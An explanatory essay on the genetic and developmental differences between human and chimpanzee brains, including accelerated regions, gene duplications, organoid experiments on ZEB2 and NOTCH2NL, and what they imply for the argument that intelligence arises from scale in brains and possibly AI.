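# How Few Genetic Changes Separate the Human Brain from Other Primate Brains, and What This Suggests about the Source of Human Intelligence

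## The argument from few genetic changes, and the background it needs

Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor that lived about six to seven million years ago. Their brains have the same main regions, the same layered cortex and, as far as anyone knows, the same kinds of neurons. Their abilities, however, are very unequal. Chimpanzees make tools, train their young to use them, and use their own experience to predict what another chimpanzee will do. But Lancaster (2024) points out in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* that no ape, however well trained, puts one sentence inside another or habitually asks questions as human children do.

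Because few genetic changes separate the human brain from other primate brains, some researchers conclude that human intelligence came mainly from having more of what apes already had. If they are right, general intelligence may not require a design unique to humans. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold a similar view of machines, which they expect to reach general intelligence by growing larger. Following the argument takes a little genetics and neuroanatomy.

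### The date of the split and the growth of the brain

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. Preuss (2013), in *Human Brain Evolution*, gives 6 to 8 million, and puts the earlier split from the macaque line at about 25 million. The argument is the same whether humans and chimpanzees split six million years ago or eight. Some published dates for this split are much older, because dates calculated from DNA depend on the assumed mutation rate. Both lines accumulate mutations after they split, so if two species differ at a fraction *d* of the sites in their DNA, and each line changes at a rate *μ* per site per year, they split *d* / (2*μ*) years ago. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.2 percent of sites that have no known function. At a rate of 0.5 mutations per billion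 sites per year, the formula gives 12 million years, the figure that appears in *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock*. But the same method puts the split between humans and Old World monkeys at 62 million years, which is hard to reconcile with the fossils, so the rate has probably not been constant.

Brains do not fossilise, but the space inside a skull is a close guide to the size of its brain. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) collects the available measurements, some of which appear below. Hominins are the species on the human side of the split.

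| Species | Mean brain volume | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (living) | 405 ml | not stated |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, about 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus*, about 4.4 million years ago | 300–350 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 ml | 15 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 ml | 25 |
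| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | 1,330 ml | more than 500 |

The average human brain is a little over three times the size of the average chimpanzee brain, while the earliest hominins had brains no bigger than a chimpanzee's. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* reports adult brain volumes of 391 to 568 ml for *Australopithecus africanus*, a later species, which overlap with the chimpanzee range of 307 to 461 ml. Most of the growth therefore came late, and Preuss places the great expansion of the cortex within the past two million years. The volume figures are rougher than they look, because the two earliest species have only one measurable skull each, and a single skull from Ngawi in Java measured 870 ml by one method and 959 ml by another.

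The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy, according to the anthropologist Chet Sherwood in Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*.

### Genes, neurons and how a brain grows

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, which geneticists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion of these letters. A gene is a stretch of the chain that specifies how to build a protein. Humans and mice both have roughly 20,000 genes, according to the notes to an interview with the geneticist Christopher Walsh on the podcast Mind & Matter, so the number of genes explains little about why their brains differ.

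A mutation is a copying error in DNA that replaces, deletes or adds one or more letters. Many mutations don't affect any protein. In comparisons between species, a mutation counts as a fixed change once practically every living human carries it and the other species lacks it.

Some copying errors are much larger and repeat a whole stretch of DNA. This is called a duplication, and it can leave the genome with a spare copy of a gene, which can change while the original keeps working. For example, humans have a spare copy of a gene called *HYDIN*. The original helps sperm swim. The copy is active in the brain, though Lancaster notes that its effect there is still unknown.

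Cells with the same DNA can do very different jobs because different genes are active in them. Regulatory elements, which are stretches of DNA that make no protein, determine when, where and how strongly a gene is active. Proteins called transcription factors attach to these elements and turn the gene up or down, and one transcription factor can regulate many genes. In *The 2% Difference*, an essay written shortly after the first chimpanzee genome was published, the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky imagines a transcription factor that activates 23 genes. If one letter changed in the gene for that factor, it might activate 21 or 25 genes instead, or the same 23 in different proportions.

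Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along a single fibre called the axon. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, and learning works largely by changing these synapses.

The cerebral cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain and contains six layers of neurons. Neurons in the deep layers mostly send their axons out of the cortex, while those in the upper layers send theirs to other parts of it. This layered arrangement repeats across the sheet in small units called columns. Different areas specialise in different functions. For instance, an area at the back of the head handles vision. Association areas, which serve abstract thought and other higher functions, take up much of the human cortex.

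All these neurons descend from progenitor cells, the dividing cells of the embryonic brain. At first, each progenitor divides into two more like itself, so their number doubles. They then turn into radial glia, the main progenitors of the cortex, whose long fibres also guide new neurons to their places. A radial glial cell usually divides into another radial glial cell and a more specialised daughter, a basal progenitor, which can divide again before its descendants become neurons. The deep layers of the cortex form before the upper layers. Extra doublings among the earliest progenitors widen the cortex and add columns, whereas extra divisions later, among basal progenitors, mainly thicken the upper layers.

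### Where the argument came from and how it runs

Preuss traces the genetic half of the argument to a 1975 paper by Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson. They compared the human and chimpanzee proteins sequenced by then and found a difference of only about 1 percent, less than the difference between some animal species that look identical. Yet humans and chimpanzees plainly differ in behaviour, anatomy and brain size. King and Wilson proposed that a fairly small number of changes in the control of genes had produced most of these differences. Stephen Jay Gould added in 1977 that such changes would have larger effects if they came early in development. According to Preuss, King, Wilson and Gould created the expectation that geneticists would find a few key changes that explained most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees.

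From the 1970s, many neuroscientists held that the cortex has much the same organisation in all mammals and varies little except in size. Preuss considers this doctrine of "basic uniformity" one reason so few people looked for differences. The methods for tracing brain connections were also invasive and killed the animal, so researchers could not use them on humans or apes. For both reasons, the lack of known differences at the end of the twentieth century was weak evidence that there were none.

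Sapolsky used simple arithmetic to connect the small genetic difference with the large difference in brain size. If one cell that will give rise to neurons keeps doubling, about a dozen rounds produce enough neurons for a sea slug, and another 25 or so produce enough for a human. Stopping a couple of rounds earlier produces a chimpanzee's brain, which is about a third of the size. Since *n* rounds of doubling multiply the number of cells by 2ⁿ, a threefold difference takes only about 1.6 rounds, and the roughly twofold difference in cortical neurons that Lancaster reports takes one. Real development is less tidy, because radial glia do not simply double, but the arithmetic shows how a slight change in when cells stop dividing could have a very large effect. Relatively few genes control that stopping point, and Sapolsky notes that some of them are among the genes that differ between the two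 species.

The full argument has five premises, of which the last two also serve as conclusions from those before them:

1. Few of the genetic changes that separate humans from chimpanzees bear on the brain.
2. Most of those few alter quantities, such as the number of cell divisions, and leave the plan of the brain alone.
3. The altered quantities explain the gap in ability between humans and other apes.
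4. So general intelligence needs no specially human architecture, meaning no regions, cell types, wiring pattern or learning rules that only humans have.
5. So an artificial system with a workable design may reach general intelligence by scale, that is, by having more units and more training.

Sapolsky applies the argument to the human brain, which he thinks needed neither a new type of neuron nor a more complex frontal cortex, but he does not discuss machines. The essayist Gwern discusses them in *Scaling Hypothesis*, which describes a theory that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large scale.

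### How each premise could fail

The claim that few genetic changes affect the brain could be false. King and Wilson had data on only a sample of proteins. In 2013, Preuss reported that at least hundreds of genes, and more likely thousands, differ in activity between the human and chimpanzee cortex. If a large share of those differences affect how the brain works, and do not merely result from a handful of earlier changes, the argument's premise is false.

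A few genetic changes could also have redesigned the brain. One altered transcription factor can change the activity of many genes, so the number of mutations does not show whether they produced a bigger brain or a differently wired one. Sherwood reports that some of the long-range connections among association areas, and between those areas and the cerebellum, are more numerous in humans than in other primates. It is debatable whether these extra connections count as new wiring or more of the same. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, accepts that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material but still attributes the difference between their brains to "a whole bag of design improvements".

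Even if the human brain is an ape brain with some quantities increased, the gap in ability might have another source. Most of what a modern adult can do depends on knowledge that earlier generations built up, and a larger brain may have been only one of the conditions for building it. The fossil record also includes cases that brain size does not easily explain. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, had a brain of some 430 cubic centimetres and yet made sophisticated tools. Tattersall and colleagues argue that *Homo sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago but began to think in symbols only around 100,000 years ago, probably with the invention of language, and that the average brain then shrank. They also believe that the brain was reorganised internally before symbolic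 thought began, so they would also reject the premise that it is just a scaled-up ape brain. Still, the number of neurons alone does not easily explain a long delay between the biology and the behaviour.

The argument could also fail because the premise about quantities covers only "most" of the gap. Extra neurons could account for the larger part of it and still be of little use without one small, specifically human change in wiring. General intelligence would then need a human architecture, even though nearly everything that changed was a quantity. In a 2013 post, *New report*, Yudkowsky suggests reading the growth of hominin brains in roughly this way. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours more of it only when the benefit outweighs that burden. Sustained growth would then suggest that something, presumably better wiring, had made each addition more useful than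 before. On that reading, brains grew partly because their design improved.

Finally, the conclusion about humans could be true and tell us little about machines. Even if general intelligence needs no plan unique to humans, some plans may still not support it. Primates had densely packed neurons and thick upper cortical layers long before humans existed, and the six-layered cortex is older still, so whatever grew in the human line was already an elaborate product of evolution. The premise about artificial systems covers this with the phrase "a workable design". Comparing human and chimpanzee DNA cannot show whether an artificial network has an equivalent of what apes already had.

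### The strong and the weak reading

People who attribute human intelligence to scale may be making a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that scale was the main thing that changed in the human lineage. The strong claim is that scale alone is enough, so enlarging an ape's brain, or any other workable learning system, would produce general intelligence.

The weak reading is a claim about what happened once, in one group of apes. It allows that many other things, such as a social life, capable hands and a long childhood, might also have been necessary, provided that they were already in place or changed comparatively little. The strong reading is a claim about what would happen if only size varied. It does not follow from the weak reading. Nor does it imply the weak reading, because scale might be enough on its own even if human evolution took a more complicated route.

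Sapolsky describes the difference between the two brains as "sheer quantity", which leans towards the strong reading. Lancaster, however, considers it unclear how much of human intelligence comes from new regions and cell types and how much from different amounts of shared ones. Applying the argument from human evolution to AI requires something close to the strong reading, because a machine does not inherit the other traits that humans share with apes.

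The two readings also need different evidence. The weak reading is about what changed in the human line and by how much, which fossils, genomes and cell counts can show. A direct test of the strong reading would mean enlarging a chimpanzee's brain, changing nothing else, and seeing what the animal could then learn. That would be unethical, so researchers instead use mice and marmosets that carry human genes, organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells), comparisons across many species and, more recently, artificial neural networks.

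## How many genetic changes there are, and which of them could matter

The premise that few genetic changes bear on the brain is hard to check by counting. The count is in the tens of millions if one includes every difference in the DNA, but only a handful if one includes just those that experimenters have shown to alter brain tissue.

### Every difference in the DNA

According to Lancaster, more than 35 million single DNA letters differ between the human and chimpanzee genomes, and insertions, deletions and other rearrangements account for over 90 million more. Together these differences make up about 4 percent of the genome, whereas the mouse and rat genomes differ by more than 20 percent.

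Since both lines accumulate mutations, only about half of the single-letter differences, roughly 17.5 million, arose on the human side. Some of these still vary among living people, so the number of fixed changes is lower. Saccone, Brancato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* that a new gene with no advantage can still spread through a whole population by chance, particularly a small one. This process, called genetic drift, can also fix single-letter changes that aren't useful.

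Earlier ape genomes had gaps, mostly where the same sequence repeats many times. Yoo and colleagues filled nearly all of these gaps for six species of ape and read 215 of 290 chromosomes from end to end. They then aligned the genomes by pairing stretches of one with their counterparts in another. Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either had no counterpart or did not pair one to one. This range covers all the apes in the study, so it is not an estimate for humans and chimpanzees alone.

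Unpaired letters are not all separate mutations, so these percentages should not be added to the earlier 4 percent to count mutations. If one species has five copies of a sequence in a row and another has eight, software cannot match the corresponding copies, even when all of them are nearly identical. A single event can also add a very long stretch. Yoo and colleagues found an average of 327 million letters of structurally divergent DNA in each line, about a tenth of the genome, and much of it consists of repeats with few genes. Chimpanzees, for example, have caps of a repeated 32-letter sequence near the ends of their chromosomes. These caps take up about 4 percent of the chimpanzee genome, and nobody knows whether they have a function.

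Duplications are more likely to matter, since they can carry whole genes. Yoo and colleagues found 41.9 million letters of duplicated DNA that only humans have, compared with 69.5 million unique to gorillas and 100.1 million unique to orangutans. The human line also gained only about a fifth as many inversions (flipped stretches of DNA) as expected for its length. So the structure of the human genome did not change unusually much. Humans and the other apes also have similar sets of genes. Each of the other apes has gained or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes relative to humans. The team searched 19,244 primate genes for any largely confined to humans and found six candidates.

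Yoo and colleagues think their results challenge King and Wilson's emphasis on changes in gene control. Each ape lineage has hundreds of duplicated stretches of DNA that produce RNA, the working copy a cell makes of an active gene, and some of these stretches may be new genes. A duplication can also change how much of an existing protein a cell makes. Experiments have linked four families of duplicated human genes, including *NOTCH2NL* and *SRGAP2C*, to the expansion of the frontal cortex.

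This is a good reason to stop treating small regulatory changes as the only explanation, but it does not show that duplications mattered more. A stretch of DNA can produce RNA and still have no function. In most of the species, about a third or more of the duplicated DNA differed between the two chromosome sets of a single animal, so much of it is not fixed in the species. The same study also more than doubled the list of regions that changed fastest in the human line, to 3,268. These regions occurred about three times as often as expected in a type of regulatory DNA that controls genes during development.

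### Regions that changed unusually fast

To narrow down the 17.5 million changes, geneticists look for DNA that stayed almost the same for a very long time before humans appeared. If a stretch is nearly identical across other mammals, mutations there were probably harmful, and natural selection removed them. When such a stretch changed an unusual amount in humans, geneticists call it a human accelerated region (HAR).

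*An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 known HARs, with an average length of 260 letters. About 96 percent lie outside the parts of genes that specify proteins. According to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease and human cerebral*, a HAR typically has about 1.7 human changes per 100 letters, compared with 0.2 changes in the chimpanzee version. All the HARs together therefore contain about 13,000 of the 17.5 million human changes, or less than a thousandth.

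The list includes only changes in DNA that had long been stable, so it leaves out potentially important changes in regulatory elements that are younger or varied more among mammals. *Human evolution*, a 2017 review, describes 524 more regions that changed quickly in humans and that stricter searches had missed. *De novo human brain enhancers created by single-nucleotide mutations* reports that changing a single letter can turn DNA with no apparent function into a regulatory element active in the brain.

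The list also omits DNA that humans have lost. Lancaster describes one such deletion near *GADD45G*, a gene active in the developing cortex. Other species have kept the missing stretch nearly unchanged. Humans have no version to test, so researchers attached the chimpanzee version to a gene with an easily detected product and put both into mouse embryos. The product appeared strongly in the forebrain. Humans therefore seem to have lost a regulatory element that works there, but the experiment does not show how the loss affected the human brain.

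The list also includes changes that probably did not help anyone. When cells make eggs and sperm, they repair mismatches between paired chromosomes, and the repair favours the letters G and C over A and T. This process, called biased gene conversion, can spread a change that has no benefit. Whalen, Inoue and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning dissection of Human Accelerated Regions in primate neurodevelopment*, estimated that about 20 percent of HARs have changes that fit this pattern. HAR2, the first HAR tested as a regulatory element in embryos, may be one of them. The team that tested it attributed its changes to adaptation, but *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* considers gene conversion a better fit.

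Whalen and colleagues also asked why a single HAR has so many changes. Suppose that humans benefited when a regulatory element became half as active. One change might have caused the whole reduction, while its neighbours spread only because they lay beside it on the chromosome. Or several changes might each have lowered the activity a little. Or some might have lowered it and others raised it, with later changes compensating for harmful earlier ones. The team used machine learning to predict the effect of every human change in 2,645 HARs. In 43 percent of the HARs, different changes had large and opposite predicted effects on whether the surrounding DNA was in an active state. In 14 percent, they had opposite predicted effects on the HAR's activity in brain development. Experiments in human and chimpanzee cells confirmed the pattern. A HAR with many changes may therefore function much as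 it did before.

Many HARs also affect other parts of the body. Whalen and colleagues found signs of activity in human brain tissue for 1,846 of the 2,645 HARs and in other tissues for 935, including 808 that showed signs of activity in both. HAR2 regulates a gene in the developing limb, and others act on genes in the skin and the testes.

The HARs that affect the brain seem mostly to have changed the activity of genes they already controlled, and seldom to have gained control of new ones. Pal, Noble and colleagues concluded this in *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions during human and chimpanzee*, after tracing which genes the HARs contact in developing human and chimpanzee neural cells. This fits the premise that evolution mostly altered quantities, although changing a gene's activity might also change how neurons connect.

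### Changes since the split from the Neanderthals

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, so the genetic changes that separate living people from them cannot explain most of the growth in brain size. Those changes could still explain differences in how the brains work.

*The cis-regulatory effects of modern human-specific variants* reports 14,042 single-letter changes, which are positions where living people all have one letter while three Neanderthals, a Denisovan (a member of another extinct human group) and 114 chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas have another. The vast majority are between genes. The count is strict because the researchers dropped any position where databases listed a variation among living people.

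Geneticists usually estimate that about a hundred proteins differ between practically all living people and Neanderthals. The exact number depends on how many genomes they compare and how many exceptions they allow among living people, but a figure of about a hundred is plausible. Between 1 and 1.5 percent of human DNA codes for proteins, so if the 14,042 changes had fallen at random, 140 to 210 of them would be in that DNA. About a quarter of random changes in such DNA don't alter the protein, and natural selection removes many of the harmful ones, which leaves roughly a hundred.

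A hundred proteins are few enough to study one by one, but they come from all over the body, not just the brain. The list also leaves out changes in regulatory DNA, which are far more numerous.

### What reporter assays can show

Researchers compare the human and chimpanzee versions of a regulatory element with a test called a reporter assay. They synthesise both versions, usually as pieces of about 200 letters, and attach each piece to a gene whose activity is easy to measure and a short barcode that identifies the piece. They put thousands of these constructs into cells at once and count the RNA copies that carry each barcode. Dividing that count by the number of DNA copies in the cells gives the activity of each version. Uebbing, Gockley and colleagues (2020), in *Massively parallel discovery of human-specific substitutions that alter enhancer activity*, screened more than 32,000 human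 changes this way.

Lancaster reports that when laboratories ran such assays in neural stem cells, tumour cell lines and neural progenitor cells, 30 to 60 percent of the tested regions differed in activity between the two species. She thinks only a very small percentage of such changes play an important role in the brain. If 30 to 60 percent of all HARs altered the brain, there would be 900 to 1,800 such regions, and the premise of few changes would be doubtful.

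The percentage calls for caution, partly because it depends heavily on which total one divides by. Pizzollo, Zintel and Babbitt (2022), in *Differentially Active and Conserved Neural Enhancers Define Two Forms of Adaptive Noncoding*, tested 2,274 pairs of human and chimpanzee sequences in progenitor cells and neurons. Both versions produced some RNA in 1,157 pairs, but only 268 pairs were active in enough repeats of the experiment for a reliable comparison. Of those, 179 differed in activity, which is 67 percent of the reliable pairs but only 8 percent of all the pairs tested. The true share could lie anywhere between, because many of the other pairs may have been active in conditions the team did not try. Only 34 of the 179 also showed signs of natural selection in humans. In the assay of the 14,042 changes since the Neanderthals, 1,791 of the sequences were active and 407 of those differed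 in activity, which is 23 percent of the active sequences and 3 percent of the total.

The assay also tests each piece of DNA outside its normal surroundings. In the genome, a regulatory element can lie up to a million letters from the gene it controls, and it works alongside other elements that may compensate for a change in it. A short piece can also be inactive when the full element is active. *Repeated mutation of a developmental enhancer contributed to human thermoregulatory evolution* describes an element that is more active in humans than in other primates. The accelerated region inside it, which contains most of the human changes, had no activity on its own in skin cells or mice, but a longer piece worked like the complete element.

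Even when its result is correct, a reporter assay tests none of the steps needed for the element to affect the brain. The element has to make the same difference in its normal place in the genome, at the right time and in a type of cell that exists in the developing brain. That difference must then change how much protein the cell makes, and the protein must change how many neurons form or how they behave.

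Experiments on whole embryos are more informative, since they show where in the body an element works. Whalen and colleagues report that laboratories had compared the human and chimpanzee versions of 29 HARs in mouse embryos and found differences in nine. An earlier study, *Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers*, found suggestive differences in five of 17. Here too, roughly 30 percent of the tested HARs differed, but researchers had chosen HARs that looked promising, and not all of the differences were in the brain.

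More recently, researchers have begun to change individual letters without moving the element. *So Fragile, So Human* describes one such experiment, which linked a HAR change to longer outgrowths in human neurons. Very few changes have such evidence. Even with the HARs that have altered brain growth in mice and the duplicated genes tested in brain tissue, there are only a handful. The count is low mostly because the experiments are slow. It is a minimum, and the number of changes that matter could be many times higher.

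### How many changes natural selection could have driven

A 1957 calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gives a rough maximum for how many genetic changes natural selection could have made. Selection replaces one version of a gene with another only if carriers of the old version die or fail to reproduce more often than carriers of the new one. A population can withstand only so many of these losses in each generation, so there should be a limit to how fast selection can make replacements.

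The calculation is simplest for an organism with one copy of each gene. Let *p* be the share of the population with the new version of a gene, and let *s* be the extra risk of death for everyone else. Each generation, a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) of the population dies for lack of the new version, and *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/*p* deaths per unit increase in *p*, as a multiple of the population size. Integrating this from the starting share *p*₀ to 1 gives total deaths of −ln *p*₀ times the population size. The risk *s* cancels out because stronger selection causes more deaths per generation but takes fewer generations.

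Humans have two copies of most genes. If one copy of the new version gives half the advantage of two, the total doubles to −2 ln *p*₀. For a version that starts as one copy in a million, the total is about 28 times the population. Haldane took 30 as a typical value and assumed that selection could remove a tenth of the population each generation. One replacement then takes 30 / 0.1 = 300 generations.

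At 25 years per generation, six to seven million years is 240,000 to 280,000 generations, which allows 800 to 930 replacements. Yoo and colleagues date the split to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, which lowers the range to 730 to 840.

Biologists have raised several objections to Haldane's limit. In 1968, John Maynard Smith and John Sved argued that he was wrong to treat the deaths for each gene as separate. If the individuals who die are those with the fewest advantageous versions overall, one death helps to replace many old versions at once, and evolution can go much faster. Many young animals also die of hunger or competition in every generation anyway, and selection may only change which ones die. A version that one percent of gene copies already had when it became useful also requires fewer deaths, about 9 times the population instead of 28. Finally, the figure of a tenth was an assumption.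 The range of 800 to 930 is therefore better read as a rough indication of scale than as a true maximum.

The limit also applies only to changes that selection drove. Drift can fix any number of neutral changes without extra deaths, so the 17.5 million changes do not conflict with it. The HARs, however, contain about 13,000 changes, more than ten times the limit. Either Haldane's limit is far too low or selection did not favour most of these changes individually. The evidence for gene conversion and for changes that spread with their neighbours shows that the second explanation is at least partly true, but changes that repair earlier damage would count towards the limit if selection drove them.

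Even if the limit were exact, the number of changes relevant to the brain would be smaller. Selected changes also affected immunity, diet, skin and reproduction, and Lancaster thinks selection was probably much stronger on reproductive organs and immune cells than on the brain. Haldane's calculation cannot be used to work out how many of the changes affected each.

### The size of the difference in bits

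Another measure of the difference is how much information it would take to turn the ancestral genome into a human one. Specifying the position of a single-letter change among three billion letters takes log₂(3 × 10⁹) ≈ 31.5 bits. Specifying which of the three other letters replaces the original takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 more, for a total of about 33 bits.

| Changes | Number | Size at 33 bits each |
|---|---|---|
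| Selected changes, at about Haldane's limit | 1,000 | 4 kilobytes |
| Human changes in HARs | 13,000 | 54 kilobytes |
| Changes since the split from the Neanderthals | 14,042 | 58 kilobytes |
| All single-letter changes on the human side | 17.5 million | 72 megabytes |

The complete human genome, at two bits a letter, would take up 750 megabytes. The figures in the table are somewhat too high because they include the order in which the changes are listed, which doesn't matter. Leaving out the order reduces the smallest list to about 3 kilobytes and the largest to about 23 megabytes. The table also omits rearrangements, which would raise the figures, but even long rearrangements need not add much. A duplication can be described by where the copied stretch begins, how long it is and where the copy goes, which takes at most about 95 bits even if the stretch contains several genes.

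These figures put an upper limit on how much information the changes added to a genome that could already build an ape. Building a human brain also requires the ancestral genome and the cells that read it, and the figures don't include that information. Even a small change can have a large effect, because a single changed letter may be in the gene for a transcription factor, which can regulate many other genes.

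The genetic differences are too few to specify the human brain's new connections one by one. Lancaster estimates that the human cortex has about 14 trillion more synapses than that of other great apes. Even if all 72 megabytes concerned the brain, there would be only one bit for every 24,000 extra synapses. A chimpanzee's genome is also far too small to list its synapses, so in both species genes can only set general rules for how neurons grow, connect and learn.

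## Genes that raise the number of neurons

A genome can control how many times progenitor cells divide before their descendants become neurons, although it cannot specify each of the brain's connections. Several of the human genetic changes that experimenters have tested seem to alter the number of divisions. These changes are therefore important evidence for the premise that evolution altered quantities without changing the plan of the brain.

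### How the cortex grows

The earliest progenitors of the cortex, called founder cells or neuroepithelial cells, form a sheet around the ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the embryonic brain. Each founder cell is a tall column that touches the ventricle at one end. After repeated doubling, the founder cells turn into radial glia, whose more specialised daughter cells move away from the ventricle.

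Some of these daughter cells become neurons directly, but most become basal progenitors. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of basal progenitor. Intermediate progenitors typically end by dividing into two neurons. Basal radial glia can divide repeatedly, renewing themselves and producing a neuron each time. Basal radial glia are rare in mice and common in primates, so they feature in most explanations of why primates have a large cortex.

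Suppose that *F* founder cells double *d* times, and that each of the resulting radial glia eventually gives rise to *k* neurons. The number of neurons in the cortex is then

*N* = *F* × 2ᵈ × *k*

One more round of doubling turns 2ᵈ into 2ᵈ⁺¹, which doubles *N* whatever the values of *F* and *k*. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 founders that double ten times become about 10 million radial glia. If each produces 800 neurons, the cortex has about 8 billion neurons. With eleven rounds, it has about 16 billion.

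Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, a difference of about 8 billion, according to Lancaster. The human cortex makes its neurons over about 112 days, so the extra ones average almost 3 million an hour. She thinks that cells divide at broadly similar speeds in all apes, and that humans probably have both more progenitor cells and a longer period of neuron production.

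Extra divisions among basal progenitors would raise *k* instead. They could also double the total, but they would mainly thicken the upper layers. Lancaster reports that the layers have the same proportions in humans as in other great apes, and that the human cortex has more columns. This suggests that the main human change came early, while founder cells were still doubling.

### ZEB2 and the length of the founder stage

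Researchers cannot ethically study ape embryos at this age, so they use organoids. In *An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain* (2021), Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues grew brain organoids from human, gorilla and chimpanzee stem cells. Three days after the cells began turning into neural tissue, the organoids looked alike. By day 10, the human ones covered about twice the area of the others under the microscope.

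The founder stage was shorter in ape organoids, which were smaller than human ones. Before a founder becomes a radial glial cell, the end that touches the ventricle narrows. The transition takes hours in mice and several days in apes. Gorilla and chimpanzee founders had narrowed by day 5, while human founders reached a similar stage around day 8. Earlier neuron production in apes does not seem to explain the size difference, because human and gorilla tissue already had different shapes on day 5, when neither contained any neurons or intermediate progenitors.

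Human founders also divided faster, once every 18.8 hours compared with 22.1 hours in gorillas. When the team put this difference into a growth model, it predicted 1.9 times as many neurons in humans. Simple doubling gives a rough check. In *t* hours, human founders complete *t*/18.8 rounds and gorilla founders *t*/22.1, so the ratio between the two populations is

2^(*t*/18.8 − *t*/22.1)

This ratio reaches 1.9 after about 117 hours, or nearly five days. The team measured division times over only two days, by which point the ratio would be 1.3. The predicted doubling therefore depends on the difference in speed lasting longer than the team filmed, and nobody counted the resulting neurons.

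To find what controls the timing, Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues measured gene activity in about 9,000 human and gorilla organoids of different ages. One gene that stood out was *ZEB2*, which makes a transcription factor that loosens the connections between tightly joined cells. It was most active on day 5 in gorilla organoids and on day 10 in human ones.

The team then switched on extra *ZEB2* early in human organoids, and the founder cells narrowed sooner. By day 10 these organoids were about a third smaller in area than untreated ones, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap with gorilla organoids. When the team disabled one of the two copies of *ZEB2* in human cells, the founder tissue instead grew larger and had fewer intermediate progenitors at first. The team also treated gorilla organoids with BMP4, a protein that acts on a related signalling pathway, and their founder cells stayed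 wider, as human founder cells do.

These experiments are good evidence that *ZEB2* helps set the length of the founder stage, but they do not identify the mutation that delayed *ZEB2* in humans. Lancaster lists four HARs near the gene and a stretch of DNA that humans lost but other species kept, but says researchers still need to test what these changes do. The chimpanzee results also came from a single cell line, and the team had to begin the neural stage two days earlier for chimpanzee cells because those cells developed faster.

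A larger sheet of founder cells doesn't guarantee a more capable brain, either. People born with one faulty copy of *ZEB2* have Mowat-Wilson syndrome, which includes intellectual disability. But the gene has other functions in the embryo, so halving its activity everywhere is very different from delaying it by a few days in the cortex.

### Duplicated genes on chromosome 1

The 1q21 region of chromosome 1 contains an unusual number of gene duplicates found only in humans. They include three shortened copies of *NOTCH2*, a gene for a receptor that helps keep radial glia dividing. The proteins made from these copies, *NOTCH2NLA*, *NOTCH2NLB* and *NOTCH2NLC*, differ by only a few amino acids.

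Other great apes have shortened copies too. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 of them in ape genomes, but probably none makes a stable protein. The three human genes have lost four DNA letters near the end. Without this deletion the protein breaks down, so the duplicates needed it to become working genes.

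The team estimates that *NOTCH2NLC* separated from the other two about 3 million years ago, and that *NOTCH2NLA* and *NOTCH2NLB* separated about 1.7 million years ago. These dates roughly match the early growth of the hominin brain. However, the duplications may be older than these estimates, because one copy sometimes overwrites part of another (gene conversion), which removes the differences that geneticists use for dating.

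In 2018, two teams reported that *NOTCH2NL* genes increase the number of radial glia. The protein they encode blocks Delta, a partner of the Notch receptor, inside the cell that makes it. This strengthens Notch signalling and delays the cell's change into a neuron. According to Lancaster, adding *NOTCH2NL* to the mouse cortex or to human progenitors increased the number of progenitors, and removing two of the genes from human organoids made cells turn into neurons too soon. The removal experiment is especially valuable because it tests the genes at their normal level of activity in human cells.

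But a progenitor that keeps renewing itself must eventually produce neurons, so Eşiyok and colleagues tested *NOTCH2NLB* together with *NBPF14*, a human-specific gene next to it on the chromosome. They injected RNA from one or both genes into single radial glia in slices of embryonic mouse cortex, and put the same genes into chimpanzee organoids.

*NOTCH2NLB* increased the division of radial glia, while *NBPF14* made more of their daughter cells leave the ventricle. In mouse tissue, 43 percent of the descendants of injected cells still touched the ventricle after a day, compared with 66 percent without the gene. Most of those that had left by the second day were shaped like basal radial glia, which are normally scarce in mice. In chimpanzee organoids, *NBPF14* nearly doubled the share of basal radial glia among the treated cells in the zone where basal progenitors gather.

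The two genes seem to work by changing the angle at which radial glia divide. When a cell splits along its length, both daughter cells stay in contact with the ventricle, but when the split is tilted, one can lose contact. In chimpanzee organoids, 6 of 11 dividing cells with *NBPF14* split at an oblique angle, compared with none of 9 untreated cells. With *NOTCH2NLB*, 10 of 12 split lengthwise. These samples are very small, but the angles are consistent with what happened to the daughter cells.

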